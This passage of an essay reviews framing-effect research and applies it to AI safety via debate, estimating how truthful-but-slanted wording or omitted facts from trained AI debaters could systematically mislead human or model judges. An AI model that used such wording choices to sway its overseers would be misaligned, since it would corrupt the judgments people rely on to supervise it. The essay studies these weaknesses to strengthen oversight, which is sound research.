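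The gap is well below the 29 points found in Many Labs 1, and listing thoughts before choosing might have reduced it. But the gap's 95% interval runs from about 2 to 30 points, and no comparison group chose without listing thoughts.

Under the theory, a frame can also affect some people and not others. Wall and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same environmental charge was called either a tax or an offset. The label changed the order of Republicans' thoughts but not Democrats', presumably because "tax" made only the Republicans think of objections.

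### Reversing the order

The reasons could follow from the choice instead of causing it, as with people's associations with ground beef. In later experiments, Wall and colleagues ran a stronger test by telling people which side to consider first, and found that this weakened the framing effect. The table gives the pooled results from *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, with the number of participants for each.

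| | People | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the frame on the order of reasons | 11,202 | 0.34 (0.27 to 0.41) |
| Effect of the frame on choice | 1,680 | 0.92 (0.74 to 1.09) |
| Effect of the frame on choice after experimenters changed the order | 1,720 | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53) |

Near the middle of the scale, the drop from 0.92 to 0.39 corresponds to a gap shrinking from about 42 points to about 19. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

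The drop probably overstates how much of an ordinary framing effect comes from the order of reasons. In a typical experiment, one group lists reasons in the order that its frame normally produces, and the other lists them in reverse. If most of the pooled experiments worked this way, the first group's instructions reinforced the frame and the second group's opposed it, so neither figure measures the frame's effect on people given no such instructions. If the two instructions were equally strong, that effect would be halfway between the two figures, at about 0.65, close to the 0.60 found in Many Labs 1. Reversing the order would then have removed about 40% of the effect, rather than the 58% calculated from 0.92.

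This evidence is experimental, so it is better than the correlations in Wall and colleagues' first experiment. But participants told to begin with the advantages of gambling may infer that the experimenter favors gambling, and some may go along with that. Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, who helped develop query theory, also co-wrote both the meta-analysis and Wall and colleagues' paper. A large replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would make the estimate more secure.

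The results help explain why asking people for reasons often fails to reduce the framing effect. People who explain a choice freely tend to start with whatever their frame brought to mind. Telling them to start with the other side changes what they consider when deciding, even though they still see only one wording.

### How much a counter-frame removes

A counter-frame gives people the other description of the same problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students had seen both wordings of the disease problem by the time they gave their second answer, so the results allow a rough estimate of how much of the first frame's effect remained.

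Let a be the percentage who gambled among students who read the loss frame second, and b the percentage among those who read the gain frame second. In their first answers, these groups had gambled 25% and 57% of the time. Over both answers, gambling was 14 points more common in the loss frame than in the gain frame, because 21% of students switched with the wording and 7% against it. With equal numbers in each order, this means

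½[(a − 25) + (57 − b)] = 14,

so a − b = −4. Students who had started with the gain frame now gambled about four points less often than those who had started with the loss frame. In their first answers, the difference was 32 points. The same calculation for the election gives a drop from 16 points to about five.

The second wording therefore offset most of the first frame's effect on the average answer. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the remaining effect in the disease problem could be zero or as large as 15 points.

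The wording still influenced some students. More than a quarter changed their choice, and three quarters of those moved in the direction of the wording they had just read. Across the whole group, the effect of the new wording and the tendency to stick with the earlier answer roughly balanced. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare the situation to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that can seem to face either of two ways but never both at once, even to people who know about both views.

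The students had also committed to an answer before they saw the second wording. Druckman tested counter-frames more directly in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using several equivalence problems, including the disease problem. Some participants read only one frame, while others read one frame and then the opposite one before answering. A third set discussed the problem in small groups, either with people who had all read the same frame or with people who had read different ones.

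Druckman found that opposing frames and mixed discussion groups limited framing effects and often eliminated them. Expertise also affected how well a frame worked. These findings are more encouraging than Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, but the philosophers in that study had seen only one wording when they answered the first problem. Knowledge may help most when people can compare two descriptions, as need for cognition did for LeBoeuf and Shafir's students.

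"Eliminated" may be too strong, because a small experiment can easily miss a remaining gap of ten points, as the research on complete descriptions showed. No direct replication of Druckman's full design appears to exist, so there is little evidence for the benefit of mixed discussion groups in particular.

Political framing also seems to have less effect when people meet competing frames. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined many experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but only small effects when frames competed. However, most political framing is emphasis framing, so an opponent's frame usually adds a fact that gives people a good reason to reconsider, whereas a counter-frame in the disease problem only restates the same outcomes.

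For the standard disease problem, a fair guess is that an explicit counter-frame removes more than half of the usual 25-to-30-point gap, and possibly nearly all of it. More of the gap probably remains when people get the missing numbers but not the opposite wording, as in DeKay's complete descriptions, where about 10 of 24 points remained. More also likely remains when people who all read the same frame discuss the problem, since they tend to start from the same reasons. If people see the second wording a week later, many may not recognize the problem and so answer it as if it were new.

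## What framing results predict for judges of AI debates

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning.

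"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking two systems where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without already knowing about the passport or hearing every other argument about the two places.

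Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory. They replace the human with a fast algorithm that labels any statement true or false, and show that if both debaters play perfectly, this judge can decide far harder problems than it could solve alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below a huge number. One debater gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

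The result assumes that the judge answers the last, small question correctly. That is reasonable when the question is whether a number is prime, because an algorithm can check this however the question is worded. It is less obviously reasonable when a human has to decide whether a treatment with 90 survivors in 100 is safe enough, since the same person might answer differently if told about 10 deaths in 100.

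Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Equivalence framing is a problem for this claim because it involves no lie. If a debater truthfully calls beef "25% fat," the opponent has nothing to refute. The opponent can only add that the beef is 75% lean and hope the judge weighs both descriptions properly.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments to find out whether human judges do this, with people also playing the AI debaters so that the research would not have to wait for better AI. They thought a biased judge who is willing to adjust could reach fair verdicts once a debater exposes the bias, but a judge who welcomes statements that suit the bias could end up further from the truth, because debaters would learn to supply such statements. Their intuition was that debate might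 work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. The judge does not have to be right every time, because Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. They worry only about systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time.

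Random mistakes by the judge slow a debater's learning, but arguing for the right answer still scores higher on average as long as that answer wins more than half the time. Suppose a debater scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the judge picks the right answer 80% of the time, with the mistakes scattered at random. Arguing for the right answer then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and arguing for the wrong one scores −0.6. Training adjusts a system using many debates, so a few unlucky losses make little difference.

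Suppose instead that the judge is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is still 80%. But on that last fifth, the wrong answer earns 0.6 on average, and more training will only make the systems give it more reliably. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge is good enough.

Framing can cause random or systematic errors in judges' decisions. If the wording of each debate were assigned at random, as it is in most framing experiments, it would help the right answer as often as the wrong one, and the errors would be random. They become systematic if the wording correlates with which answer is right. This could happen because debaters choose wording that helps their side, or without any strategy, because people usually describe one kind of fact in the same way, such as always giving medical results as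 survival rates.

Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring systematic error with trial debates in fields like mathematics, where the right answers are known. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, that people may have unnoticed biases, and that it is unclear how low the systematic error must be. They limit their argument to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, partly because they expect less systematic bias there. They also suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. Such a rule could let a debater reject any description that gives only deaths or only survivors.

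### How far wording might move a judge

The disease problem offers a starting point for a rough prediction. Its effect size in Many Labs 1 was d = 0.60, which converts to a shift in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of

0.60 × π/√3 ≈ 1.09.

Adding 1.09 to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by about 3. For now, we assume that switching to the opposite wording causes this shift regardless of the question or how sure the judge is.

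Favorable wording roughly triples the odds that a judge chooses an answer. If the judge starts with a 50% chance, the odds rise from 1 to about 3, and the chance rises to about 75%. Unfavorable wording cuts the odds to about a third. A judge with a 90% chance of choosing the right answer drops to about 75%, because the odds fall from 9 to about 3. At 99%, the odds fall from 99 to about 33, and the chance drops only to about 97%.

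The shift is smaller with DeKay's complete descriptions. The share of people choosing the gamble rose from 25.0% to 34.9% when the wording changed, an odds ratio of 1.61, or a shift of about 0.47 in log-odds. This smaller shift may be the better guide to a debate in which both sides state all the facts. The table applies both shifts to a judge's chance of choosing the right answer.

| Wording favors the right answer | Wording opposes it, standard shift | Wording opposes it, complete-description shift |
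|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 75% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 75% | 85% |
| 99% | 97% | 98% |

These shifts are measured between opposite wordings. If neutral wording falls halfway between them, then under the standard shift, a judge who is right 90% of the time with neutral wording would be right 84% with unfavorable wording.

A drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% means that the judge makes about three times as many mistakes. This matters if people act directly on the judge's verdicts, but it matters less for training, where the main question is whether the right answer still wins more than half of its debates. Under the standard shift, unfavorable wording makes the right answer lose most of its debates only if it would have won less than 75% of them with favorable wording (62% under the complete-description shift). If the judge would otherwise be right 90% of the time, a debater defending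 a wrong answer would win only a quarter of its debates even with the best framing, so it would win more by defending the right answer.

The framing results predict that framing will distort training mainly on questions that judges find difficult. This is a problem because those are the questions debate is meant to help with.

The constant shift is an assumption, and no experiment described so far tests it near 99%. DeKay's results give it weak support at lower percentages. When gambling was rare (11% in the gain frame), changing only the verb shifted the log-odds by 0.72, more than the 0.47 for complete descriptions. But people rarely gambled in those problems because of how he described the gambles, not because the evidence showed that gambling was the wrong choice.

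The calculation also treats a percentage for a group as if it were one person's uncertainty. Suppose 80% of judges are certain of the right answer and the other 20% are split evenly, so the group is right 90% of the time. If the wording affects only the undecided judges and lowers their accuracy from 50% to 25%, the group's accuracy drops to 85%, not to the 75% that the constant shift gives. The constant shift would then exaggerate the danger for questions that most people find clear.

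### Small shifts in a long argument

In some versions of debate, the debaters split the main question into smaller claims, split one of those again, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the human to judge. The human rules only on that claim. This saves the judge time, but it also lets a dishonest debater break an easy question into claims so hard to check that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both know it exists. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

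*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep AI debaters from winning with arguments too tangled to check. One system, the prover, breaks the question into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so a tangled argument no longer helps the prover.

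A correct argument is sure to win under these rules only if it is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. In a stable argument, small changes in the unconditional probabilities of the sub-claims do not have a large effect on whether the main claim is true. Their original definition used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that they corrected in a version dated July 2026.

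Stability is a property only of the argument, so it does not guarantee that judges will give the same answer however the question is worded. Wording matters here only because it can change the probabilities of the sub-claims, and the damage a given change does depends on the argument's structure.

If a conclusion needs nine independent sub-claims to be true, each with a probability of 99%, its probability is 0.99⁹, or 91%. If unfavorable wording lowers each sub-claim to 97.1%, as the standard shift would, the conclusion drops to 77%. Now take a conclusion that needs any five of nine independent sub-claims, each with a probability of 90%. The standard shift lowers each of these sub-claims much further, to 75%, but the conclusion only drops from 99.9% to 95%.

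Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If the only available arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the protocol rejects them and people don't get the correct answer. An honest estimator can still win on average when a dishonest prover offers an unstable argument for something false.

This guarantee doesn't extend to mistakes by the human judge. The theory represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question. "Is surgery with 90 survivors in 100 acceptable?" and "Is surgery with ten deaths in 100 acceptable?" are separate questions, and the definition doesn't require an oracle to answer them the same way. If people say yes to the first and no to the second, the protocol can find the answer that follows from either response, but it can't determine which response is correct.

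### What could shrink or enlarge the effect

The disease problem has no right answer, so no evidence can correct someone who leans toward the gamble because of the word "die". In a debate about a factual question, the evidence should move most judges back toward the truth.

But a right answer helps only if people can recognize it. In Tversky and Kahneman's money gambles, people reliably avoided the worse pair only when they saw the combined outcomes side by side. A good debater could show a judge the same kind of comparison.

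The opponent is the other main safeguard. Explicit counter-frames seem to remove more than half of the framing gap in the disease problem, and a debater rewarded for winning has a strong reason to offer one. But the opponent has to notice that the wording is doing harm, and replying takes up part of a short debate. Some wording choices may hardly matter even without a reply, since gain and loss messages that urge the same action are almost equally persuasive.

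The main reason to expect larger effects is that trained debaters would choose their words to win. Psychologists usually write one pair of wordings and test it, while a debater in training tries many and keeps using those that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that different accurate ways of stating a fact shift a judge's log-odds by amounts that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical wording would have very little effect. The best of 100 would shift the log-odds by about 1.25 on average, enough to move an undecided judge from 50% to 78%.

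Leaving out facts can shift judgments even more than rewording them. DeKay's 71-point gap came from descriptions that omitted half of the gamble but contained no false statement. In a debate, an opponent could supply the missing half in one sentence. A judge can also learn little from a debater's choice of wording, because debaters choose their wording to persuade.

If both debaters are equally successful at finding persuasive wordings, their efforts will cancel out. But one answer may be easier to word persuasively than the other. For instance, it may be easier to make a medicine sound bad than good, because its failures are easier to picture than its successes. The judge would then lean the same way on every question about medicines, even if both debaters did their best, and more training for both would not remove this error.

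The complete-description shift of 0.47 probably overestimates how much framing would move a judge when the question is an ordinary factual one and the opponent is alert. This is less certain if the debaters have trained for a long time against one kind of judge, because the wording in framing experiments was not optimized in anything like the same way.

### Experiments with human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems debate questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges did better than AI judges under every set of rules the researchers tried, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. The second result is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill helps the side with the truth more than the other side, although the more persuasive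 debaters may have just been better at finding relevant passages in the stories.

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people, none using such hidden text, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

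Each participant picked which of two statements they thought was true, read one debate, then chose again. In the debate, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, true or false, and the participant could ask it questions. Researchers call this setup consultancy.

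Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = .028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one-sided advice, a change that could easily be due to chance. Other participants also judged a debate on their own before discussing it in a group, and their results help show how reliable the improvement is.

| What participants received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
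| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. It was also the largest, and that group had the most room to improve because it started lowest. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, which puts the 95% interval for final accuracy at roughly 48% to 68%. That interval includes 50%, so on these data alone, the group's final accuracy may have been no better than chance.

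The first three groups all judged the same kind of debate, so their results can be combined. Working back from the percentages, about 324 people went from 48% to 59% correct, with a margin of error of about five points on the final figure. The debates therefore seem to have helped by about ten points rather than 16. It is less certain that debate works better than one-sided advice, because the final accuracies of the first group and the advice group differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15.

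Carro and colleagues mention other limits. They wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. The questions were unfamiliar but simple, and did not require long chains of reasoning. The debaters argued for their assigned statements and were not trained to win debates, so the results apply to ordinary arguments rather than the most misleading ones an AI system could find.

The experiment did not vary the framing, but its judges' 57.6% accuracy can be compared with the earlier table. If 57.6% were their accuracy with favorable wording, unfavorable wording would reduce it to 31% under the standard shift and 46% under the complete-description shift, so the right answer would lose most of the time under either. More confident participants would be somewhat safer. In the debate and discussion groups combined, judgments made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right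 75% of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of all judgments.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 judges on AI debates about detective stories. Restyling one side of a debate moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side. This figure is half the difference in verdicts between restyling one side and restyling the other.

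### Language models as simulated judges

People cannot judge every debate that training requires, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. Buhl and colleagues also assume a simulated judge, and they point out that systematic errors can come from people's own judgments or from the simulation's predictions of them.

The aims of simulating a human judge and judging well conflict when it comes to framing. A perfect simulation would copy the human framing effect, including the mistakes it causes. A model that ignored framing would be a worse simulation but possibly a better judge. A developer needs to know which of these a model does, but experiments suggest that it may neither copy the human effect nor ignore framing.

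Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that makes quick decisions for other software. It returns a choice and a probability for each option rather than text. They gave it the original framing problem and an edited version, each in both frames and with the options in both orders, and collected 250 answers for each combination.

In the original problem, Jev picked the certain option every time in the gain frame and 97% of the time in the loss frame. In the edited problem, it picked the certain option in all 1,000 answers. Someone who looked only at these choices would conclude that framing had almost no effect on Jev.

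The loss frame substantially changed the probabilities behind the choices. In the original problem, it raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34.3 points, from about 5% to about 40%, judging from the confidence scores that Imperatrice and colleagues report. In the edited problem, it lowered that probability by 10.7 points, from about 31% to about 21%.

One possible explanation is that Jev learned the usual human answers from the many texts that discuss the disease problem, then answered differently when the details changed. Imperatrice and colleagues do not show this, because they used only one original and one edited scenario, and any difference between the two could have changed the answers. Repeating the same prompt hundreds of times also gives a precise result for that prompt only.

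Even so, a framing effect that shifts the probabilities could matter without ever changing the top choice. Software might act on a decision only if its probability is above 80%, and prover-estimator debate uses the estimator's probabilities directly, so a shift could change the course of the debate.

Other models do change their choices. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote thousands of moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas while trying to preserve the facts, and found that this reversed 28.6% of the models' decisions on average. They also measured how often the same models changed their decisions after a plain paraphrase with no intended frame. Averaged over the three small open models in their main experiment, the results are:

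| Change to the text | Decisions reversed | Reversed by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses particular values | 41% | 20% |
| Stresses short-term or long-term results | 30% | 20% |
| Describes one option more vividly | 13% | 15% |

Much of the 28.6% therefore reflects models changing their answers whenever the wording changes. Vivid descriptions had no more influence than ordinary paraphrases. The other two kinds of rewriting did have more influence than paraphrases, but they are closer to emphasis framing than equivalence framing. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which most readers would take as a different claim.

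Clear rules seem to protect models better. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models decisions with explicit criteria, such as a loan that required a credit score of at least 680. Adding an emotional story about the applicant's hardship made almost no difference (h = 0.003), but the models usually responded correctly to changes that should alter the decision, such as raising the score from 672 to 700. The story added irrelevant material instead of restating the facts, so this was not a test of equivalence framing either. Still, the result fits the idea that wording has less influence when the judge can check which answer is right.

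Debate may not make model judges more reliable. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models without an assigned belief showed no significant change. Arguments that help people may therefore mislead a model judging in their place.

A developer could check a simulated judge by giving people and the model the same questions in both wordings and comparing the size and direction of their framing effects. The questions would have to be new, because a check that used only the famous problem would have missed the reversal in Jev's probabilities.
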